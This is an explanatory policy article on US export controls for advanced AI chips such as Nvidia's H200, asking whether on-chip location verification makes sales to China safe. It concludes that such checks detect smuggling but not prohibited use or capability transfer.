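# Whether on-chip verification makes it safe to sell advanced AI chips to rival states

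## AI chips, export licences and the state of US policy

On-chip verification uses a chip's own hardware or firmware to prove to an outside party which chip it is, roughly where it is, or what it is doing. Some US policymakers and researchers hope it could allow chip sales to more buyers abroad, including buyers in rival states, because the exporting government could check on the chips after the sale. The main objection is that a chip can stay where its licence requires and still train and run a rival's most advanced AI models. Sales of American chips to China are the main case. Both the rules and the sales have changed several times since December 2025, so any statement about them needs a date.

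### What the chips do

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor that does this arithmetic quickly by multiplying and adding large blocks of numbers in parallel. The American company Nvidia is the leading supplier, and the dispute over chip sales to China centres on its H200.

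Training finds the model's weights. The accelerators run the unfinished model on a batch of data, measure how far its output is from the desired output, work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust all the weights slightly. They repeat this with batch after batch of text, which can total trillions of words. Inference means running the finished model. A chatbot makes one pass through the weights for each word or word fragment of its answer.

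Training a large model requires many chips because the arithmetic would take one chip centuries and the model does not fit in one chip's memory. Developers therefore split the model across chips that constantly exchange results. Producing a single answer (inference) takes little computation by comparison, but a popular service has to produce millions of answers at once, and AI agents that plan and use tools generate far more text per task than a chatbot does. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says in its sustainability report for fiscal 2026 that it expects demand to keep growing as AI expands from training into inference and agents.

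The amount of calculation, or compute, follows from four quantities:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is about the speed of an H200 working with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation for 30 days (2.59 million seconds), they perform 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.59 million × 10,000, or about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. One such chip would take about 820 years to do the same work. A government that licenses the sale can set the peak speed and the number of chips beforehand,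 but the buyer controls utilisation and running time for as long as the hardware lasts.

### What an export licence is

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient, usually with conditions on who may use it and for what. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for accelerators. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS decides on exporters' applications together with other agencies. An applicant's chances depend heavily on the review policy BIS has announced for that class of goods. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case" review, the application has a real chance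 on its merits.

The US has restricted China's access to advanced Nvidia chips since 2022. Chinese AI companies call the resulting shortage the critical bottleneck to their progress, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours strong controls.

### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee (JD Supra legal summary, 2026). The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which Nvidia has since followed with Blackwell and then Rubin. But it is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, the downgraded chip Nvidia had designed for China, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

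The legal text followed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January 2026. It moves certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they fall below two ceilings. Their "total processing performance", which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed, must be under 21,000. The chip in the example above scores about 16,000. Their memory bandwidth must also be under 6,500 gigabytes per second. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), a memo from another think tank, IAPS, explains that processing performance determines how fast and cheaply a chip can train a model. Memory bandwidth determines how quickly the chip can move data to and from memory, which affects the size of model it can train and how efficiently it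 works.

An exporter who wants case-by-case review has to certify several things:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- The exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave, to confirm that their performance matches the application. The lab may test a sample from each batch.
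- The sale does not break the existing bans on military and other prohibited users and uses.
- The Chinese customer will screen its own clients and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that re-exports, exports from abroad and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial. So do exports to Chinese-owned companies in third countries. The American laboratory test also lets the government collect a 25% import tariff of 14 January, because the chips are made abroad and must enter the United States for testing before they go on to China.

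The rule's supporters and critics disagree about how much the conditions achieve. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, argued in a press release (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". IAPS replies that BIS has almost no leverage once the chips are in China. Washington cannot switch off an H200 remotely, and the threat of refusing future sales means little to a buyer that already has several hundred thousand chips. This objection seems right for the conditions on customers, which rest on Chinese firms' promises about what happens inside Chinese data centres. It is weaker against the performance ceilings and the 50% cap, which BIS can check before anything ships. The laboratory test is also a form of verification, but it covers only what a chip can do on the day of the test. CNAS suggested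 that BIS could add location verification as a partial remedy.

The 50% cap is also the part of the rule that comes closest to addressing the objection about rival AI models, since BIS says the conditions are meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. CNAS estimated in January that the cap would let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. The administration can tighten or loosen the rule at any time.

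### How many chips China has bought

Chip companies have sold far fewer chips to China than the rule would permit, as far as outsiders can tell. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that on 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason for the halt. The Standard reported as late as December that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, but that was the company's description from August and was out of date.

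The $2.4 billion is about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives for the same quarter, which ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products and that Nvidia has not said how much came from the H200, so converting it into a number of chips takes some guesswork. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian report that relays Reuters, put the planned price at around $27,000 per H200. At that price, the total would be about 89,000 chips if all the revenue came from H200s.

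*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story published by CNA in November 2026, cites unnamed sources who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. They said Beijing had not approved large-scale imports because it was wary of dependence on American technology, though several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, that many chips would cost some $16 billion, nearly seven times the quarter's licensed sales to China. Intermediaries may hold part of the stock, or the sources may have the number wrong. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters.

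The evidence shows at most that tens of thousands of licensed H200s had reached users in mainland China by November, with a much larger but less certain number waiting outside the mainland. Beijing's reluctance seems to have limited the total more than the American cap did. The legal trade also extends beyond the H200. In the same story, Reuters reported Chinese orders for more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, though some or all of these cards may not have been delivered.

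### The Chip Security Act

The January rule requires no on-chip verification after export. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would begin to change that. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes its central clause, which gives the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on covered chips before they are exported. MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips* lists the other provisions of that version. Exporters would have to report tampering and diversion (the movement of a chip, or of access to it, to a place or user that the licence does not allow). The Commerce and Defense Departments would study further security mechanisms and could require them later. Each year for three years, Commerce would also recommend how to make export controls more flexible and ease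 shipments to more countries. This last provision reflects the hope that on-chip verification will justify looser controls.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills described in The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026): the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed to keep all three in the final package, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia,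 chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so as of 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passage, though not yet law.

Eastland describes the current requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. A system that counts a customer's stock could therefore satisfy it without pinpointing each chip's location. The requirement concerns where chips are and who has them. It does not cover what an authorised owner computes, or limit how many chips that owner may buy or how fast they may run. The 2025 version left any such mechanism to the later studies. Limits on which chips may go to China come instead from the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

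### Nvidia's commitments and the December hearing

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make chip tracking compulsory for some customers, although it belongs to an industry group that had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States will have to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that confirms the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. For comparison, CNAS cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips alone by the end of 2025.

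TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) outlines how the system works. The customer installs open-source software on its servers, which reads operating data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and Rubin chips, the tool adds attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by which a chip proves its identity or the software it runs. Attestation is not available on Hopper chips, including the H200, the one Nvidia chip at the centre of the China policy. Nvidia gave no timetable for the new requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

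In the same announcement, the company accepted that Congress and the administration should set limits on which chips go to countries of concern "and in what quantities", IANS reported. This was a considerable change for a firm that had lobbied against such limits a year earlier, and it came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was to testify in public.

Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage* hearing on 3 December. He told senators that export compliance is essential to national security and that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", as quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports that he also said in his opening statement that the government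 sets policy and Nvidia must follow it, that Fleet Intelligence will help detect and prevent smuggling, and that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

Senators tested that last claim against the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation over suspected smuggling. In November 2025 Huang had said publicly that Nvidia had found no diversion to China. But Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June of that year, and Huang said he learned of this only later, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. The exchange helps explain why tracking appeals to Congress, since tracking would give the government evidence that does not depend on what a seller believes about its customers.

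The senators objected to more than smuggling. In the opening statements in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott also objected to Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Southeast Asia (the subject of a Commerce Department rule in November), and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the Chinese military's use of American AI technology. A check on a chip's location is much more relevant to some of these concerns than to others, and it would not flag an H200 operating in the Chinese data centre named on its licence.

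## Three risks of a chip sale and what on-chip checks can detect

A licensed chip sale carries three risks for the exporting government. They differ in what goes wrong and in the evidence that would reveal it.

Diversion means that a chip, or access to it, reaches a place or user that the licence does not cover. Access counts because a customer can run programs on a chip in another country over the internet.

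Prohibited use occurs when a chip's authorised holder uses it for a purpose the licence forbids, such as weapons work. The chip is still in the approved building and under the approved company's control.

Capability transfer is the gain in a rival's AI development and deployment that comes from authorised use of the chips it bought. Without breaking any rule, a Chinese company might buy H200s under licence, install them at the licensed address, and train a better model than it could have trained without them. Uplift is the size of this gain compared with what the rival would have had without the sale.

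"Safe" therefore has three meanings. With respect to diversion, a sale is safe if every chip stays at its licensed address with its licensed user, which an inspector can settle with a yes or no for each chip. With respect to prohibited use, it is safe if no chip does forbidden work. That is also a yes-or-no question, but it is harder to answer because a rack of accelerators running weapons simulations looks the same as a rack running a chatbot. Capability transfer has no such test. One H200 adds almost nothing to China's AI industry, but a million might add a great deal, and full compliance with the licence does not reduce that gain. The sale is safe in this sense only if the total gain stays below a level the seller has decided to accept.

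### The kinds of verification

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that the US government, exporters or outside auditors could put in place within about a year. It groups the methods by what they check. End-location verification checks whether chips remain in authorised places, end-user verification checks whether the companies that buy or get access to the chips are legitimate, and end-use verification checks whether anyone is using the computing power for prohibited purposes.

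Detecting diversion requires both end-location and end-user checks, because the chip can move or someone else can get access to it. Detecting prohibited use requires end-use checks. No check on the list covers capability transfer, because a buyer who trains a frontier model on licensed chips has not violated export controls. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that shows, with high confidence, whether someone has committed such a violation.

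| Kind | Method | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-location | Tracing chips through export documents | Relatively established | Low |
| End-location | On-site inspection | Established | High |
| End-location | Fixed cameras in the data centre | Relatively established | Medium |
| End-location | Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium |
| End-location | Recalling randomly chosen chips at short notice | Novel | High |
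| End-location | Timing a chip's answers to a known server | Novel | High |
| End-user | Enhanced background checks on customers | Established | Medium |
| End-user | Audits of the exporter's background checks | Relatively established | Medium |
| End-use | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low |
| End-use | Audits of computing supplied by cloud companies | Novel | Medium |

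*Ratings by Avellar and Grunewald.*

A method rated "high" is difficult to evade for every adversary Avellar and Grunewald considered, from smuggling brokers to well-resourced companies linked to a state. A sophisticated adversary can get around a method rated "medium", and a moderately resourced one could defeat a "low" method alone. They state in an appendix that the ratings rest on their own judgement "rather than empirical testing", and nobody has tested the methods against real smugglers.

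In a case described in the same paper, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro fooled an on-site inspection, a method with a "high" rating. According to the 2026 indictment, the men set out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers in place of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check whether the equipment runs.

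The ratings are rough judgements, but three of the six location methods are rated "high", while no end-user or end-use method is. Only the timing method depends on the chip's own hardware or firmware. The others need documents, cameras, company records or people handling the equipment, although inspectors on site could also verify a running chip's identity cryptographically. For the next year or so, then, on-chip verification mostly means checking which chip is responding and roughly where it is.

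### How delay-based location verification works

GPS would seem the obvious way to locate a chip, but satellite signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and are easy to falsify. Most proposals instead measure how quickly the chip answers a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* takes the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The check would run as follows:

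1. The manufacturer builds a secret cryptographic key into each chip and keeps a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the chip with the secret key can produce one.
2. A "landmark" server at a known place, say Kuala Lumpur, sends the chip a challenge (a random number that it has never used before) and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signed answer back.
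4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that this particular chip answered. Because the number was new, the answer must also have been made after the challenge went out.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, the figure that *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses for a pure fibre connection. The message has to go out and come back, so only half the time counts towards the distance:

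maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server, since signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond and must go both ways. If the operator can't be sure that the whole route is fibre, it has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

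This single answer proves that the chip is within 1,000 km of Kuala Lumpur, and therefore not in China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away, and any valid answer over fibre within 19 milliseconds rules it out. The answer does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore and a large part of Indonesia are also within 1,000 km.

The true distance is nearly always shorter than the calculated one because cables do not run straight, routers delay messages, and the chip needs a moment to sign. These delays make the circle larger. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* reports a small test from British Columbia in September 2024, in which ordinary response times from Microsoft's Azure cloud gave a distance that stretched across the Pacific. The calculation used the full round trip instead of half, but even half that distance would be of little use.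 A working system therefore needs landmarks close to the data centres it checks. A very wide circle gives an inspector a reason to look, but it does not prove that a chip has moved.

Using several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (100 km) and says this is enough to identify the country almost perfectly. That claim seems too generous for places like the Malaysian state of Johor, which lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, but this accuracy is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China.

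A location check collects very little information about the customer. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the check would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". He meant this as reassurance about privacy, but it also means the check can't detect prohibited use or capability transfer.

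Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another possible design, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm to each other that they are still together. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group at once, but the method would not show where the group was.

### Cost, maturity and blind spots

The timing method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $12.5 million roughly every 15 minutes last quarter. The cost estimates exclude investigating whatever the system finds. They go back to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which found that software alone would be enough.

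The method is "novel" only in that no export-control agency uses it yet. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a small team of software engineers built a prototype for Nvidia's H100 in a few weeks. Transformer adds that they used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. The foundation also expects that a firmware update could add chips already abroad to the system.

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the main options: timing methods (often called the ping system), site inspections and sworn statements by companies. The Chip Security Act would also accept the latter two. Infobae, relaying *MIT Technology Review*, reports that CSET found the ping system to be the cheapest. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli report that draws on the same magazine, says CSET also called it the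 most effective. Infobae attributes the view that the ping system is the hardest to evade to the magazine, not to CSET, so the finding on cost is better supported than the finding on effectiveness.

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method can be spoofed. Their "high" rating therefore looks optimistic when the adversary is a state, though deceiving the system about thousands of chips for years would be much harder than deceiving it about a handful.

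A more ordinary weakness is that the check works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. It cannot locate chips in transit, which is when smuggling typically happens, on established trade routes, according to investigators' findings reported by Transformer. A central register of chips would help. If BIS knew that 2,000 chips should have come online in Johor by March and none had, it would have reason to investigate. But the chips might be running in China by then, and a location check cannot switch them off.

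Data centres that stay off the internet for security reasons pose a similar problem. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* suggests periodic on-site audits for them. The random recalls in the table would also work. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which is hard to do if the chip is in another country. Avellar and Grunewald think the burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. Operators of one fleet of 1,056 accelerators replaced about 0.45% a year.

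Someone also has to act on the alerts. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using the timing method first and sending inspectors only when something looks wrong, because BIS has little money for anything else. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal 2027, but they expect that would still be too little.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to such a system in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia now intends to make compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. It began as an optional software update. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes how it would estimate a chip's position from communication delays to Nvidia's servers, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) confirms that the current version still uses this method.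 Nvidia made the tool generally available for free in May 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a company blog post that month presented it mainly as a way for customers to see all their processors in one place, monitor their health and check their integrity.

Nvidia's tool doesn't support attestation on Hopper chips, and without a signed answer, a short delay shows that some machine nearby responded, but not which one. The hardware could probably support signed answers, since a prototype for the H100, a Hopper chip like the H200, used the chip's own cryptographic identity. TRT World reported that Nvidia was looking for ways to support older chips, so a signed location check on the H200 seems achievable if Nvidia or Congress wants one.

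It is less clear how far BIS could rely on the results. Nvidia runs both the servers and the cloud service that collects the data, so the evidence would come from the company that sold the chips. Avellar and Grunewald would also leave the landmark network to the manufacturers, but BIS would decide when to request checks. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will establish location during BIS audits.

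Nvidia was slow to accept that any of this was practical. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said the company's representatives told him privately that they could meet the act's requirements but "never put anything in writing", according to a Spanish-language report in Infobae. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

### Four test cases

In the simplest form of diversion, a chip licensed for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, ends up in China. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on. Shipments can range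 from a handful of chips to 10,000.

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary widely. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the Chip Security Act, cites 140,000 in 2024. AI Frontiers cites about 100,000 for the same year, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was tiny compared with the computing power China already has. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips", as quoted by Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

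A location check is designed for this situation. Once the chip is running in China, its responses take too long to reach Kuala Lumpur, or it stops responding. Either way, BIS has a reason to investigate the Malaysian buyer before approving another order.

If a chip stays in Malaysia but its owner rents it to a Chinese laboratory, it still responds to the landmark server in a millisecond or two and passes the location check. TecnoAndroid makes the same point about Fleet Intelligence, that knowing where an accelerator is does not show who is using it.

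Whether the rental counts as diversion depends on the rules at the time. Avellar and Grunewald explain that in July 2026 US export regulations did not directly cover cloud access, though BIS could restrict it through licence conditions. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that in November Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, so almost half could still come from Chinese ones. Later that month BIS issued a rule restricting remote access for companies with headquarters in China and several other countries. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. TecnoAndroid gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, while Tom's Hardware says it takes effect 90 days after publication.

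A rental that was lawful in October could therefore become diversion a few months later, even though the chip had not moved and the laboratory was still training the same model on it. Evidence of the diversion is in the cloud company's customer records. Enhanced background checks could reveal that a Malaysian customer has a Chinese parent company, but Avellar and Grunewald regard them as a way to screen customers before a sale, not to monitor them afterwards.

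The third chip is in China, at the address on its licence. Its owner, who is also a military contractor, uses it to simulate missiles. This is prohibited use, but the chip passes the location check. If the owner rented the chip to a separate military contractor, the offence would be diversion of access, and the chip would still pass.

The CAIS Action Fund cites a case in which civilian technology ended up in this kind of work. An American company pleaded guilty and paid $140 million because the Chinese military had used its software to simulate hypersonic missiles. A chip seller faces a similar difficulty. The only ready method for checking a direct buyer's purpose is to compare its declared use with its line of business, and a front company with a plausible business could pass this check. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, including work on weapons of mass destruction,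 may need fairly little computation. An auditor might notice an unusually large workload but probably not a small one, which a state could run on its own or smuggled chips anyway.

The last case is a licensed chip in China whose owner, an ordinary technology company, uses it with thousands of others to train a commercial frontier model. This chip would also pass the location check and every other check in the table. The buyer is who it claims to be, its business matches its declared use of training AI models, and an inspector would find every serial number in place. Nothing would count as a violation unless the licence limited the amount of computation, which auditors would then have to measure, or required chips that can refuse to run.

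Location checks therefore detect only one of the four cases, the smuggled chip. The rented chip and the military chip break a rule, or may break one, and a diligent investigator could discover this by other means. The commercial model breaks no rule, so there is nothing to investigate, even though it may do more for China's position in AI than the other three cases combined.

### What supporters say verification would allow

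Supporters of location verification claim it would let the United States export more chips. The reasoning goes back at least to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), which argued that chip controls are hard to target well because officials and exporters cannot reliably see what happens to chips after a sale. A government that cannot tell honest buyers in a region from smugglers will tend to restrict them all.

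The clearest official version of this argument is in a draft bill from August 2025 on the website of the House Rules Committee (2025). It says that better detection of smuggling would allow "increased flexibility in export controls", thereby "opening the door for more international partners to receive streamlined and larger shipments". American legislators do not use "international partners" to refer to China.

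The CAIS Action Fund argues that BIS currently has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and more exports, which lead to more diversion. With location verification, it says, "American companies can export more chips, strengthening our economy." It seems to mean exports to countries other than adversaries, since the same page compares selling chips to China with selling it F-35 fighters and complains that every chip sold to an adversary is one fewer for American firms. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly hopes for "the aggressive diffusion of America's AI technology stack worldwide without inadvertently uplifting foreign adversaries". AI Frontiers identifies the beneficiaries as "swing states", countries on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, where the risk of smuggling now hinders deals.

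Two supporters of on-chip checks explicitly exclude rival states. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, writes that the Chip Security Act does not reduce the need for export controls, because American companies should not sell their most advanced technology "to those that hope to use it against us". *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes giving firms that adopt security measures better access to markets in allied or neutral countries, "though not in adversarial countries such as China or Russia".

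None of these supporters proposes freer sales to China in return for location checks. One of them, rebuilding.tech, excludes such countries, citing the risk that they would get round the security measures. That objection concerns the quality of the checks, so it would no longer apply if engineers built a check that nobody could evade. Dorsey's objection would still apply, because it concerns what the buyer does with the technology.

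BIS already makes it easier for data-centre operators in third countries to obtain chips if they are approved as National Validated End Users. According to rebuilding.tech, applicants must now be able to verify that the chips have not left the intended country, and delay-based checks are one accepted way to do so. Buyers and resellers seem willing to accept such checks. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its orders approved.

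A made-up example shows why the argument is reasonable for those countries. Suppose Malaysian companies buy 10,000 chips and smugglers take 1,000 of them to China. If location checks halve the share smuggled, China gets 500, and the United States could sell Malaysia twice as many chips without China getting more than before. Rented access would need separate controls. But if a licensed buyer in China orders the 10,000 chips, China gets all of them, however well the checks work.

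## The argument that verified chips still transfer capability

The objection to relying on verification has four premises:

1. More compute lets an AI developer train better models, run more experiments and serve more users.
2. The sale gives the rival compute it would otherwise lack.
3. Verifying where a chip is and who owns it leaves authorised use unrestricted.
4. The rival's resulting gain in AI harms the seller's security.

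If all four are true, verification alone does not make the sale safe.

This conclusion does not by itself justify a ban, because the seller might accept a small gain in the rival's capability. The case for a ban must also show that no other condition of sale could keep that gain small enough. Supporters of volume caps, compute accounting and usage limits believe such conditions could.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make, and on how many of the sold chips merely replace ones that Chinese companies would have smuggled or rented abroad. The other premises matter only if sales give Chinese companies access to more chips than they would otherwise have.

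### Who makes the argument

Chris McGuire makes the most sweeping version of this argument in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a response to the January rule. He is a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He claims that no chip export policy towards China can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". In his view, Washington cannot let many chips through, set conditions that exporters can meet, catch those who break them, and still keep China's gains small.

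McGuire, who would deny China all AI chips, cites the January rule as evidence. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, is scarce worldwide, so an honest exporter may be unable to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. BIS will block most sales if it applies this certification requirement strictly, and the chips will go to China anyway if it doesn't. McGuire adds that the Commerce Department could hardly prove that a company knew its certification was false.

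One rule is not enough evidence that every possible policy would fail. The supply condition is meant to protect American customers from shortages, and BIS could replace it with a lower cap, which is much easier to check. McGuire's argument is stronger for the conditions on Chinese buyers, since those depend on what happens inside China.

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* comes closest to making the full argument. It claims that H200s would greatly strengthen China's frontier models, that Washington cannot separate the buyers from the Chinese military, and that once the chips are in China, it is nearly impossible to verify who uses them and for what. Better verification would address the last claim but not the four premises above, which apply even if verification works perfectly.

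Some people accept much of the argument but are less alarmed. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, agrees that H200s would give China's AI a real boost, but thinks the number of chips matters far more than the model of chip. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, separately argues in *Transformer* that location verification makes sense only while the US government still wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that the government may soon stop wanting to.

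### Evidence that compute limits Chinese developers

Phillips-Robins describes three uses for a large stock of chips, and they match premise 1. Developers train major new models, the biggest of which need tens or hundreds of thousands of recent chips. They test new designs and training methods, which took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. They also answer customers' requests. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, serve more than 800 million users a month. These uses reinforce each other because revenue from better products pays for more research.

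In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, McGuire and his colleague Michael Horowitz both report that Premier Li Qiang and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, have publicly named a shortage of chips as a limit on Chinese AI. Such statements could be partly an appeal for looser controls, but export requests also suggest a shortage. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, describe licensing data that a House committee released in November 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, including about 950,000 for the internet company Alibaba. A company that expects BIS to cut its request has reason to ask for more than it needs, but these orders are still very large for firms that already have enough chips.

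The most specific evidence concerns BIS's November rule on overseas data centres, which requires licences for large blocks of computing power (above the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100s) that Chinese companies rent abroad. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that losing all access to overseas computing power could stretch the usual six months between its major releases to a year or more (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The person added that computing capacity in China could not make up the shortfall.

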